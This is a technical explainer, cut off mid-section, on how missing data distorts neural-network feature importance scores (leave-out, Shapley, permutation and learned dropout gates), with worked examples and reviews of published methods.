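# Does a neural network's feature importance measure how informative an input is, or how often it is recorded?

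## What a missing value does to an importance score

A feature importance score is a number meant to measure how much an input matters to a predictive model. Researchers use these scores to choose which genes to study next, or to check whether a model depends on something it shouldn't. Real tables have missing values, but most methods for computing the scores assume a complete table.

Suppose a blood test predicts an illness well but is so expensive that doctors order it for only one patient in ten. A neural network trained on the hospital's records has test results for only those patients. For each of them, the result may be the best evidence in the file. But it can improve only one prediction in ten, so a less informative variable that is always recorded, such as age, may add more to the network's overall accuracy. The test can therefore reasonably be judged more important than age or less.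 In *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data*, von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues (2025) distinguish full-data importance, which a variable would have if the records held every value, from observed-data importance, which it has in the records as they are. It is a mistake to compute one and interpret it as the other.

### Gaps, and what models do with them

A variable's completeness, q, is the share of records that contain a value for it, and its missing rate is m = 1 − q. The blood test has q = 0.1. Its informativeness is how much knowing the result improves the prediction, given everything else in the file. This does not depend on q, so a rarely recorded test can still be very informative.

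Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops one tube in ten. They are missing at random (MAR) when the chance depends only on recorded information, as when doctors order the test for patients over sixty and every patient's age is on file. They are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance depends on something absent from the records, often the missing value itself, as when the patients with the worst levels are too ill to give blood. Missingness is informative if the gap itself helps to predict the outcome. This never happens under MCAR, so it is the easiest case to begin with.

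A neural network needs a number at every input, so modellers must fill in missing values, a step called imputation. The simplest method uses the variable's average; better ones predict the missing value from the patient's other variables. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, compared six methods, from the plain average to a generative neural network. Many modellers also add a mask, an extra input for each variable that is 1 where the value is real and 0 where it is imputed. Without a mask, an untested patient who is assigned the average has the same input as a patient whose measured level is average.

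### Four ways to score a variable

Leave-out importance compares the best possible model that has the variable with the best possible model that lacks it:

$$I_j = R^*_{-j} - R^*$$

Here R* is the lowest expected loss that any model can reach with all the variables, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest without variable j. Statisticians call the method LOCO, for "leave out covariates", and in practice they train a second model without the variable. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend a slightly modified form of it as the simplest and most reliable measure. They also point out its weakness, which is that x_j scores zero if another variable duplicates it perfectly, however strongly the outcome depends on x_j.

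Permutation importance leaves the trained model f alone and shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient gets some other patient's value:

$$P_j = E[L(y, f(x^{\text{shuffled } j}))] - E[L(y, f(x))]$$

L is the loss, and a large rise means that f made heavy use of the column.

A Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Applied to one prediction, it adds the variables one at a time, notes how far the prediction moves when x_j comes in, and averages that movement over every possible order:

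$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)]$$

S runs over the sets of variables that exclude j, p is the number of variables, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the values in S are known. To score a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute values of φ_j over the records. They can also define v(S) as the reduction in expected loss that S makes possible, so that φ_j describes the whole population directly.

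The learned gate belongs to neural networks. Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017), in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, put a random switch z on each input, which either lets the value through (z = 1) or replaces it with zero (z = 0). Training then adjusts each input's dropout probability, the chance that its switch is off, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(y_i \mid f(x_i \odot z_i)) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j} z_{ij}$$

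where M is the number of records in a batch and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term rises when the switches remove something useful. The second charges a price λ for every input that stays on. An input that keeps a low dropout probability despite the price counts as important.

### The model and the world

People use importance scores to learn what a particular trained model relies on, or what a variable reveals about the outcome regardless of the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the two can differ even for Shapley values computed on a single linear model. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value ignores the correlations between inputs when filling in unknown ones. It gave body mass index a score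 of zero, correctly, since the model had no access to it. The other version keeps the correlations and gave body mass index a positive score, because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

Chen and colleagues think each version has its use. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did with the application. In a test on records from a lending site, the team set applicants' features to the average one by one, following each version's ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the version that breaks correlations. A cancer biologist, by contrast, uses the model only as a tool for learning about genes. The team took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40. The loan test is a little circular because it used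 the model's output to judge the rankings, which should favour a score based on how the model uses its inputs. The gene result is more informative because the right answer came from outside the model.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several senses in which a variable can be unimportant, including that the prediction function ignores it, that it adds no information to the other variables, that dropping it does not reduce accuracy, and that changing it in the world has no effect. They do not choose one definition over the others. They warn that a score can be stable from one analysis to the next and still measure the wrong thing, a warning that applies especially to data with missing values. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write the difference between a variable's true predictive value and its estimated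 score as the sum of two errors, one from the imperfect fitted model and one from the finite evaluation sample. Their simulations have no missing values. Missing values add another error, the difference between the actual population and the population as recorded, which neither a better model nor a larger sample reduces.

### Two variables, one of them incomplete

A small example shows how large that distance can get. Let the outcome be

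$$y = x_2 + \text{noise}$$

so that x₂ does all the work. A second variable, x₁, has no influence on y but correlates with x₂ at 0.8. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 and follow a joint normal distribution. Every record contains x₁. Values of x₂ are missing completely at random at rate m, and the mask is among the model's inputs. The loss is squared error.

*Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) shows that the optimal predictor under squared error consists of a separate predictor for each pattern of missing values. Here there are only two patterns. When x₂ is present, the best prediction is x₂ itself, and x₁ adds nothing. When x₂ is missing, the best prediction replaces it with its expected value given x₁, which is 0.8x₁. *NeuMiss networks* (2020) proves that this substitution is optimal for normally distributed inputs under both MCAR and MAR. The weight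 on x₁ therefore rises from 0 to 0.8 whenever x₂ is missing. This is an instance of a general formula in *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022), which redistributes the missing variable's coefficient to the remaining variables in proportion to how well they predict it.

The losses below exclude the noise, which no model can remove. The full model has zero error when x₂ is present. When x₂ is absent, x₁ accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance of x₂ and leaves 0.36, so the full model's expected loss is 0.36m.

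Withhold x₂ altogether and the best model predicts 0.8x₁ for everybody, at a loss of 0.36. The leave-out importance of x₂ is the difference:

$$I_2 = 0.36 - 0.36m = q(1 - 0.64)$$

Withhold x₁ instead. The best model uses x₂ where it can and otherwise predicts the average, 0, which costs the whole variance of 1. Its loss is m, so

$$I_1 = m - 0.36m = m(0.64)$$

With complete data, x₂ scores 0.36 and x₁ scores 0. This matches the formula Verdinelli and Wasserman derive for linear models, which multiplies the squared slope (here 1) by the part of the variable's variance that the other inputs cannot explain. The two scores are equal when 36% of the values of x₂ are missing. When half are missing, x₂ scores 0.18 and x₁ scores 0.32, even though x₁ does not affect the outcome. When only one in ten is recorded, as with the blood test, x₁ scores sixteen times as high as x₂, the variable that produces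 the outcome.

The table adds two other scores for the same optimal model. The Shapley scores divide up the reduction in expected loss. The permutation scores come from shuffling x₂ only among the records that have a value for it, with the mask held fixed.

| Share of x₂ missing | Leave-out: x₂ | Leave-out: x₁ | Shapley: x₂ | Shapley: x₁ | Permutation: x₂ | Permutation: x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
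| 0% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 0.26 |
| 36% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1.15 |

Shapley and leave-out scores reverse the ranking of x₁ and x₂ at the same percentage of missing values. With two variables they must, because under both methods the difference between the scores equals the difference between how well x₂ and x₁ each predict alone. Permutation importance doesn't reverse the ranking until 61% of values are missing, because shuffling replaces a true value with a false one and the fixed model still gives the false value full weight, whereas a model retrained without x₂ can use x₁ instead. At 50% missing, two analysts with the same data and the same perfect model could therefore publish opposite rankings without either making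 a calculation error.

These numbers all describe the model correctly, because the optimal predictor relies on x₁ in half of the records. They are misleading only as evidence about what drives y.

The way the gaps are filled also affects the importance scores, even when the predictions don't change. Suppose the analyst writes 0.8x₁ into every gap in x₂ before training. The best model then predicts the value in the x₂ column, which gives every patient the same prediction as before. But x₁ now scores 0 on both leave-out and permutation, and at 50% missing the permutation score of x₂ rises to 1.64, the sum of the two earlier scores. The scores now credit x₂ with information that still comes from x₁. The full text of the paper, reprinted in von Kleist's *Deciding What to Measure* (2025), describes this as a serious and common source of bias, because imputing from the other variables before calculating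 importance suits neither full-data nor observed-data importance.

An analyst could also drop every record with a gap. Under MCAR the remaining records are a fair sample, so the scores are 0.36 and 0, the same as with full data. *AICO* (2025), which presents a significance test for feature importance, likewise states that MCAR gaps do not systematically bias its results. But if ten variables are each 90% complete and their gaps fall independently, only about 35% of the records remain. The full-data scores may also not be the useful ones. If the hospital will keep testing one patient in ten, an engineer who wants to know what the test contributes to the deployed model needs the observed-data score, and *AICO* allows for that case as well.

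Some teams check whether their ranking depends on how they handled missing values. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on the UK Biobank health study, first filled the gaps with random draws unrelated to the patient, then refitted the same 38 variables with a tree-based program that accepts gaps. The same six variables, including age, ranked highest both times, and most changes were shifts of a few places in the middle of the ranking. This suggests that the choice of method had little effect. But the same values were missing from the data both times, so a variable that scored low because few participants had a value for it could have scored low in both versions.

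### The completeness rule

The result for x₂ does not depend on the normal distribution or on squared error. When values of x_j are missing completely at random and the other variables are complete, the best model has loss R* in a share q of the records and loss R*₋ⱼ in the rest, since without x_j it can do no better than a model that never had it. The leave-out importance of x_j in the recorded data is then

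$$R^*_{-j} - (qR^* + mR^*_{-j}) = q\,(R^*_{-j} - R^*)$$

If a model predicts as well as the data allow and values are missing completely at random, a variable's leave-out importance equals its full-data importance times its completeness. Variables correlated with the incomplete one gain importance, but not necessarily by the amount it loses. In the example, x₂ loses 0.36 for each unit of missing rate and x₁ gains 0.64, because x₁ becomes the only source of the information the two had shared and also partly compensates for the missing x₂ values.

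The rule depends on these assumptions:

- The gaps are MCAR. If they are informative, the mask has predictive value of its own and the score can rise as completeness falls.
- The model is optimal for each pattern of gaps, which takes enough data, enough flexibility, and a mask or something equivalent. A real network may fall short. Von Kleist found that a classifier trained on gappy data gave lower full-data scores than one trained on complete data, even with both evaluated on complete data.
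- The score is leave-out importance, with the best model refitted after the variable and its mask are gone. In the example the loss-based Shapley value of x₂ also shrinks in proportion to q, and so does its permutation importance, but the other variable gains at a different rate under each score.
- Completeness is the same in the data used for scoring as in the data used for training.
- The other variables have no gaps.
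- The correlated variable can stand in for the missing one.

That last condition can fail. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use an outcome that is the product of two independent variables, Z and W, plus noise. Neither variable helps predict the outcome without the other. Deleting half the values of W at random halves the importance of W, as the rule predicts, but it also halves the importance of Z, even though no values of Z are missing. Gaps in one variable therefore raise the importance of variables that can substitute for it and lower the importance of variables that are only useful in combination with it.

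When other variables have gaps too, and the gaps fall independently across variables, the importance of x_j is still its completeness q times a measure of usefulness, now averaged over all the combinations of other variables that a record might contain. In the example, if both variables are half complete, x₂ scores 0.34 and x₁ scores 0.16, which restores the correct order. x₂ stays ahead whenever the two are equally complete. The reversal comes from one variable having more gaps than its substitute, so a dataset with many gaps spread evenly may be safer to interpret than one with a few gaps concentrated in the best variable.

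Von Kleist's experiments include a simulation close to this situation. Three variables had weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 in the outcome and were recorded 75%, 50% and 30% of the time, with values missing completely at random. Leave-out importance rose from the first variable to the third when computed on the full data, but it was about the same for all three when computed on the data with gaps, because more missing values offset the larger weights. The simulation is only a loose test of the rule, since all three variables had gaps and the outcome also depended on their values at the previous time step. But it shows the effect in a trained neural network, which isn't guaranteed to be an optimal predictor.

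## Dropout Feature Ranking: reading importance from a learned gate

The completeness rule describes scores that compare the losses of models. A learned gate's score is instead set during training, as the dropout probability that minimises some objective. How much missing values lower the score depends on that objective, and it differs quite a lot between the two in common use.

Dropout was invented to reduce overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training data instead of finding patterns that hold elsewhere. At each training step, dropout sets randomly chosen internal units to zero, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. The modeller usually picks one dropout probability, such as 0.5, for a whole layer. Chang and colleagues instead learned a separate probability for each input during training.

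### From a trained network to a ranking

Their method, Dropout Feature Ranking, starts with a network that already predicts the outcome. The analyst adds a gate to each input, sets every dropout probability to 0.5, and trains the gates while the network's own weights stay fixed. Sorting the inputs from lowest to highest dropout probability gives the ranking. (The paper calls its trained parameter θ a dropout rate, but in its formulas θ is the probability that an input stays on. Here p is always the probability that the gate removes the input, so p = 1 − θ.)

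The objective is the prediction loss plus a penalty λ for each input kept. Chang and colleagues chose to count the inputs kept so that they wouldn't have to pick a dropout rate in advance, as they would in a standard Bayesian treatment, which penalises gates for departing from that rate. They set λ by cross-validation, at values from 0.001 to 1 depending on the dataset, and raised it gradually from zero so that the penalty wouldn't close gates before the prediction loss had any effect.

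Training by gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a slight change in each probability, and a switch that is only ever 0 or 1 has no slope to follow. The solution came from Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, who replaced the switch with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

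Here u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number into that range. All the randomness is in u, so the software can calculate how z̃ changes with θ. The temperature t controls how closely z̃ resembles a real switch. Chang and colleagues used t = 0.1 throughout. At that temperature and θ = 0.5, u = 0.6 gives z̃ = 0.98 and u = 0.4 gives z̃ = 0.02, and z̃ falls between 0.1 and 0.9 in only about one draw in nine. The chance that z̃ exceeds one half is exactly θ at any temperature.

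### How well the rankings did

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on two simulations of 10,000 records each, where they knew the correct importance ranking. In one, 20 of 40 variables contributed to the outcome, and a random factor cancelled each contribution with a probability that rose from 0 for the first variable to 95% for the twentieth. The first variable therefore counted as most important because it affected the outcome most often. This is close to treating frequency of recording as importance, although no input values were missing. In the other simulation, variables affected the outcome only as products of pairs.

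Each ranking's score was its Spearman correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other methods compared included random forests (large collections of decision trees), the linear methods LASSO and Elastic Net, a test of each variable on its own, and Deep Feature Selection, an earlier method that puts a trainable weight on each input. There were also two simple checks on the trained network: one replaced a variable with its mean, and the other shuffled its values.

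| Method | No interaction: all 40 | No interaction: top 5 | Pairs: all 40 | Pairs: top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout Feature Ranking | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Replace with mean | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Shuffle | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Deep Feature Selection | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| LASSO | 0.10 | 0.86 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

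The gates did well, but hardly better than replacing each variable with its mean, which takes no training. This is expected when the network is fixed, because closing a gate sets the input to zero, which is the mean of a standardised column. Both methods therefore measure almost the same drop in performance. The main difference is that other gates open and close at the same time, so the gates also measure how much each input helps when the inputs that could substitute for it are missing.

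The team then tested the method on four real datasets: deaths among 9,105 hospital patients, particle types in a physics experiment, shares of online news articles, and the release years of 515,345 songs. These datasets had no true ranking to compare against, so the team kept the top few variables from each method and measured accuracy, either with the other inputs set to zero or after retraining the network. The gates were significantly better than the alternatives for the top 5 variables in the physics data and the top 20 in the song data. They were not the best for every small set of variables, and on the hospital data a random forest predicted better than the neural network. Finally, the team ranked genes by their relevance to a drug response. Only two of the network's top ten genes were also in the random forest's top ten, and without a true ranking, the team couldn't determine which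 list was better.

Missing values matter most in the team's intensive-care data from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical records. Chang and colleagues filled every gap with a zero, added indicators of which values were missing, and trained a recurrent network, which processes measurements in time order. Heart rate had the highest recording rate among the ten top-ranked variables, at only 2.43%, but ranked sixth. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, ranked third with a rate of 0.20%, and lactate ranked seventh with 0.11%. Neither appeared in the random forest's top ten, where every variable had a rate of at least 0.86%.

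So a variable can be useful for prediction even if its recording rate is low. The rates are probably shares of moments rather than of patients. A daily blood test leaves most moments empty, but one result may be enough for a prediction about the whole stay. Doctors also order lactate tests when they are worried, so the indicators let a network learn from the order as well as the result. The ranking therefore gives little evidence of how lactate would score if its values were missing at random.

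### Concrete dropout and the entropy reward

Gal and colleagues were not trying to rank inputs. They used dropout to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are, by running the same input through many random sets of switches and looking at the spread of answers. The right dropout probability for this depends on the amount of data, and finding it by trial and error is slow for large networks. They therefore trained one probability per layer jointly with the weights, adding this penalty to the average prediction loss:

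$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M \rVert^2 - K\,H(p)\right], \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

N is the number of records, M holds the layer's weights, K is the number of units that feed the layer, and l is a constant fixed in advance. The new term is the entropy H(p), which measures how unpredictable a switch is. It is zero for a switch that is always on or always off, and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 at p = 0.5. The objective subtracts this entropy, so training pushes p towards 0.5. This effect weakens as the number of records grows, because of the factor 1/N.

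The experiments followed this pattern. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned dropout probabilities were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On a set of standard regression datasets, the probability for the input layer always fell to essentially zero. That suits a network meant to predict, but inputs whose dropout probabilities are all close to zero would be hard to rank.

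### What gaps do to a single gate

Suppose records contain a value for some variable in a share q of cases, and zeros fill the gaps. Closing the gate on an observed value raises the loss by D on average. Closing it on a gap does nothing, because the input is already zero. A gate with dropout probability p therefore adds pqD to the expected loss. If the objective also rewards entropy with weight L, training minimises

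$$J(p) = p\,qD - L\,H(p)$$

The derivative of H(p) is log((1 − p)/p). Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

$$qD = L\log\frac{1-p}{p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{qD/L}}$$

Completeness and usefulness appear in the formula only as their product, qD. The table compares a strong variable with one that is a fifth as useful.

| Completeness q | Dropout probability, D/L = 2 | Dropout probability, D/L = 0.4 |
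|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.499 |

The strong variable recorded a fifth of the time gets the same 0.40 as the weak variable recorded every time, so the gates alone don't distinguish them. As completeness approaches zero, p approaches 0.5 for every variable, which is also the value for pure noise (D = 0). Penny-Dimri, Bergmeir and Smith (2022) observed this pattern in a trained network in *Dealing with missing data using attention and latent space regularization*.

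An analyst who knows q can, in principle, recover D/L by dividing log((1 − p)/p) by q. This works well enough at 20% completeness but is unusable at 1%, where a dropout probability of 0.495 implies D/L = 2, but 0.485 implies 6 and 0.505 implies −2. Random variation between training runs could easily change p by more than 0.01.

How many values must be missing before the gaps matter depends on L. For a single gate in the objective of Gal and colleagues, leaving aside the term for the weights, L is 1/N, so the exponent is qN × D, the number of observed values times the usefulness of each. With 10,000 records and D = 0.01, the exponent is 100 for a complete variable and 10 at 10% completeness, and p is practically zero for both. At 1% completeness the exponent is 1 and p is 0.27. Gaps thus affect this gate as a smaller dataset would. With a stronger entropy reward, they begin to matter at much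 higher completeness.

### A charge for every input kept

Dropout Feature Ranking has no entropy reward. With its fixed charge, a single gate minimises

$$J(p) = p\,qD + \lambda(1-p)$$

This is linear in p, so the minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The gate keeps the variable (p = 0) if qD is greater than λ and drops it (p = 1) if qD is smaller, so the cut-off in completeness is q = λ/D. With D = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the gate keeps the variable if more than a quarter of its values are present. It drops the variable at 20% completeness, yet it keeps a complete variable with D = 0.06, which is less than a third as useful.

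The same argument applies to any number of independent gates. The expected loss is linear in each gate's probability when the others are fixed, so some combination of fully open and fully closed gates is always at least as good as any mixture. Fully minimising the objective would therefore sort the variables into two groups without ranking them within each group. The intermediate probabilities that produce the ranking must come from something else, such as the smoothed switches and the limited training of 100 to 400 passes through the data. A gate whose qD is far above the charge has a steeper slope, so its probability can move further from its starting value of 0.5 during training. Completeness therefore affects the order as well as the cut-off, though probably less regularly than in the entropy formula, because Chang and colleagues' optimiser rescales its steps.

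If the objective contains both terms, p = 1/(1 + exp((qD − λ)/L)). The cut-off then becomes a gradual slope, and p for a variable with almost no recorded values is above 0.5 instead of at 0.5.

The problem arises partly because the penalty applies to every record, even when the variable's value is missing. If the objective applied λ only to observed values, the total penalty would be qλ(1 − p), and the variable would stay whenever D exceeded λ, regardless of how often it was recorded. Scaling the entropy reward by q would have the same effect on the other gate. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the analyst wants full-data or observed-data importance.

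One recent method makes the penalty depend on completeness in the opposite direction. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) presents a version of LASSO that penalises each variable by λ + αm, so variables with more missing values are more likely to drop out of the model. Applied to the gate above with α = 0.05, this rule would raise the completeness cut-off from 25% to 40%. Because the formula explicitly includes missingness, users can see that a low score may reflect gaps in the data. A fixed penalty also favours more complete variables, but less visibly. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, still uses a fixed penalty on the expected number of open gates and applies the same gates to every patient in a batch.

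Cutting sparse variables can help prediction, so it may not be a flaw. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) tested cut-offs set by hand. For intensive-care patients, accuracy peaked when the models left out variables with more than about 95 to 97.5% of values missing. For long-term patient records, keeping every variable worked best. The paper attributes this difference to intensive-care staff taking many redundant measurements, while doctors in long-term care mainly order the tests they need. A single penalty λ would be too lenient for intensive care or too strict for long-term records.

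### The two-variable example with gates

The derivation treats D as a constant, but D depends on what the network does when the gate closes. In the earlier example, x₂ produces the outcome but is sometimes missing, while x₁ is always recorded and has a correlation of 0.8 with x₂. We can use the optimal predictor for that example as the fixed network, with a gate on each variable.

Suppose first that closing the gate on x₂ sets the value to zero but the mask still marks it as present. The network treats the zero as a real measurement, ignores x₁ and predicts 0, which adds 1 to the error. The gate on x₁ matters only where x₂ is missing, and closing it there adds 0.64. On average, closing the gate on x₂ therefore adds q and closing the gate on x₁ adds 0.64m, so the ranking reverses when 61% of the values of x₂ are missing. The ranking from permutation importance, which also feeds false values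 to a fixed model, reverses at the same point.

If the gate also changes the mask, a dropped value looks like any other gap. The network then relies on x₁, and losing x₂ adds only 0.36 to the error as long as x₁ is available. As with leave-out importance, the ranking reverses at 36% missing, whatever the value of L. Which variable ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the gate changes the mask, a software detail that a paper might not mention. With half the values missing and L = 0.25, the first design gives x₂ a dropout probability of 0.12 and x₁ 0.22, so x₂ looks more important. The second design gives x₂ 0.28 and x₁ 0.16, so x₁ looks more important.

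The calculation also assumes that values are missing completely at random. If doctors order a test mainly for difficult cases, the average D over observed values describes only those cases. If the gate also hides the mask, and missingness itself predicts the outcome, closing the gate makes predictions worse even for records with no value, so the score of a sparse variable can rise. D will probably also change as more values go missing from the training set, because a network with few examples of a variable may never learn to use it properly. In that case p rises faster than the formula predicts.

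### Training the gates and the network together

By keeping the network fixed, Dropout Feature Ranking also prevents the weights from compensating for the gates. Weights trained alongside the gates can do this most easily when the gates are soft, meaning they multiply an input by a number instead of randomly removing it. For example, a gate of 0.25 followed by weights four times as large leaves the prediction unchanged.

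In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested such gates on simulated brain recordings. Their network estimated four physiological parameters from seven summary features, and they compared the gates with leave-out importance. Leaving out total signal power reduced the share of variance explained by 0.21, about five times as much as leaving out any other feature, yet the gates ranked it lowest or second-lowest. Across nine training runs, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for gates that shared a fixed total. The independent gates did not reduce accuracy, so a poor model can't explain the disagreement.

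Deshmukh and colleagues had complete data and no penalty on open gates, so nothing in their objective pushed the gate on a useless input to close. Their score also multiplied the gate by the size of the input. With the gate alone, the correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.21 but stayed negative. The result is a strong reason to distrust soft gates trained jointly without a penalty. It is less relevant to random gates, because larger weights cannot restore a value that the gate has removed.

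Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) criticise Dropout Feature Ranking in *FairFS*, arguing that later layers can distort the scale set by the gates. They found a mismatch between the gates and the following layer in a model trained on advertising clicks. That mismatch is their only evidence against Dropout Feature Ranking, because their accuracy comparisons test their own method against other gates but leave it out. If the gates are trained after the network, as Chang and colleagues intended, the later layers cannot adapt to them. In either case, the gradient that sets each gate passes through all of those layers.

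### Gates that respond to each record

Many newer networks combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as a scan and a blood panel, and calculate new gate values for each record. *SimMLM* (2025) gives a missing modality a weight of exactly zero, and the weights of those present add up to one. *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (2025) reports that standard gates can stay high even when an input is missing or unreliable, and proposes basing them on the network's confidence in its prediction from that input. The gate in *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) is meant to suppress a modality that is misaligned, weakly informative or missing, so a low value could have any of these three causes.

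*Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) also uses dropout probability to measure reliance, but its training schedule drops a modality more often if the modality accounts for a larger share of the gradients. A high final dropout probability therefore means that the network relies heavily on the modality, whereas in Dropout Feature Ranking it means that the network relies little on the input.

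Researchers have rarely examined what such gates show when inputs are missing. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured accuracy as more modalities went missing, but not whether the models credited the modalities that were present. With per-record gates, an analyst can at least separate a modality's weight from how often it is recorded. Suppose every patient has a blood panel, one in five also has a scan, and each gets a weight of 0.5 when both are available. Under the *SimMLM* rule, the scan's average weight over all patients is 0.1 and the blood panel's is 0.9. Among patients who had a scan, both average 0.5.

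## The spiral experiment: deleting an informative variable step by step

When gates respond to each record, an analyst can restrict the analysis to patients who had a scan. That isn't possible when a network learns a single dropout probability per variable for the whole dataset. If training also rewards entropy, the gate formula predicts that even a highly informative variable's dropout probability will drift towards 0.5 as its values go missing. Penny-Dimri and colleagues in effect tested this prediction by giving a network a variable that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, deleting a growing share of its values, and tracking its gate.

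### A network without imputation

The team mainly wanted a classifier that could train and predict on incomplete tables without filling in missing values; the gate was secondary. Their latent space attention model turns each recorded value into a vector, a list of numbers. An attention mechanism weights these vectors and combines them into a single point in a latent space, from which the network predicts the outcome. A missing value has no vector, so the network combines only the others. Even an empty record has a point, which represents complete uncertainty about the outcome.

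During training, each variable also has a gate that randomly removes the whole variable from a record. The gates use the smoothed switches of concrete dropout, and the network learns their dropout probabilities along with its weights. A removed variable has no vector, just like a missing one, so the network processes both in the same way.

The test data were points on two interleaved spirals, one per class. A point's two coordinates together show which spiral it is on, but either one alone reveals little, because the arms of both spirals cross every vertical and horizontal line many times. Two more variables were added: x₃, which was pure noise, and x₄, a signal equal to the class label (0 or 1) plus a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The experiment was repeated 30 times.

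Penny-Dimri and colleagues then deleted values of x₄ in steps, from 0% to 99%, and left the other three variables complete. The dropout probability of x₄ rose towards 0.5 and approached that of x₃. The dropout probability of one spiral coordinate stayed at 0.32 until 60% of x₄ was missing, and was 0.33 at 80% and 99%. They concluded that the model gives more importance to variables with less missing data, even when the variable with missing values is informative.

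### How good a predictor x₄ was

By the end of the experiment, the gates ranked x₄ about level with random numbers, even though x₄ alone is a near-perfect predictor of the class. It lies between 0 and 1 for points in class 0 and between 1 and 2 for points in class 1, so checking whether x₄ exceeds 1 classifies practically every point correctly without a neural network.

But the coordinates also determine the class, so the network could predict it without x₄. Leave-out importance would therefore give x₄ a score of about zero even with no values missing. The completeness rule still holds, but the q(1 − 0.64) of the two-variable example becomes q(1 − 1), which is zero at any completeness.

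A Shapley value does give x₄ credit, since it also asks what x₄ adds before the coordinates are available. Suppose that a single coordinate is worthless by itself, that the pair is perfect, and that the total reduction in loss counts as 1. In two-thirds of the possible orders, x₄ comes in before at least one of the coordinates and contributes q. In the other third it comes last and contributes nothing. Each coordinate contributes the full 1 when it completes the pair before x₄ comes in, which happens in one order out of six, and contributes m when it comes last, in one order out of three. The scores are

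$$\phi_4 = \frac{2q}{3}, \qquad \phi_{\text{coordinate}} = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{m}{3}$$

With complete data, x₄ has an importance score of 0.67 and each of the two coordinates has a score of 0.17. All three scores are equal when 50% of x₄'s values are missing. When 99% are missing, x₄'s score falls to 0.007 and each coordinate's score rises to almost 0.5.

The random gates resemble the Shapley value here because both take into account how useful x₄ is when a coordinate is absent. If both coordinates have a dropout probability of 0.32, at least one of them is dropped in 54% of training passes, and x₄ is then very useful. Training therefore favors keeping x₄'s gate open when the data are complete, even though the variable's leave-out importance would be low.

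The low final score is defensible as a measure of x₄'s importance in the observed data. Because x₄ is recorded for only one point in a hundred, and the coordinates can classify that point anyway, the network loses almost nothing without it. But the score would mislead someone deciding what to measure. A single value of x₄ settles the class of any point, so a researcher who could record only one variable should choose it. The experiment also deleted values only from x₄. If the coordinates had been just as sparse, the gates might still have ranked x₄ above them.

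### How far x₄ moves the representation

The team's other evidence comes from distances in the latent space. They argued from information theory that adding a variable to a record should move the record's point less if the variable carries little information or has many missing values. They first tested the claim about information with complete data, using the attention model and a second design, an ensemble of networks.

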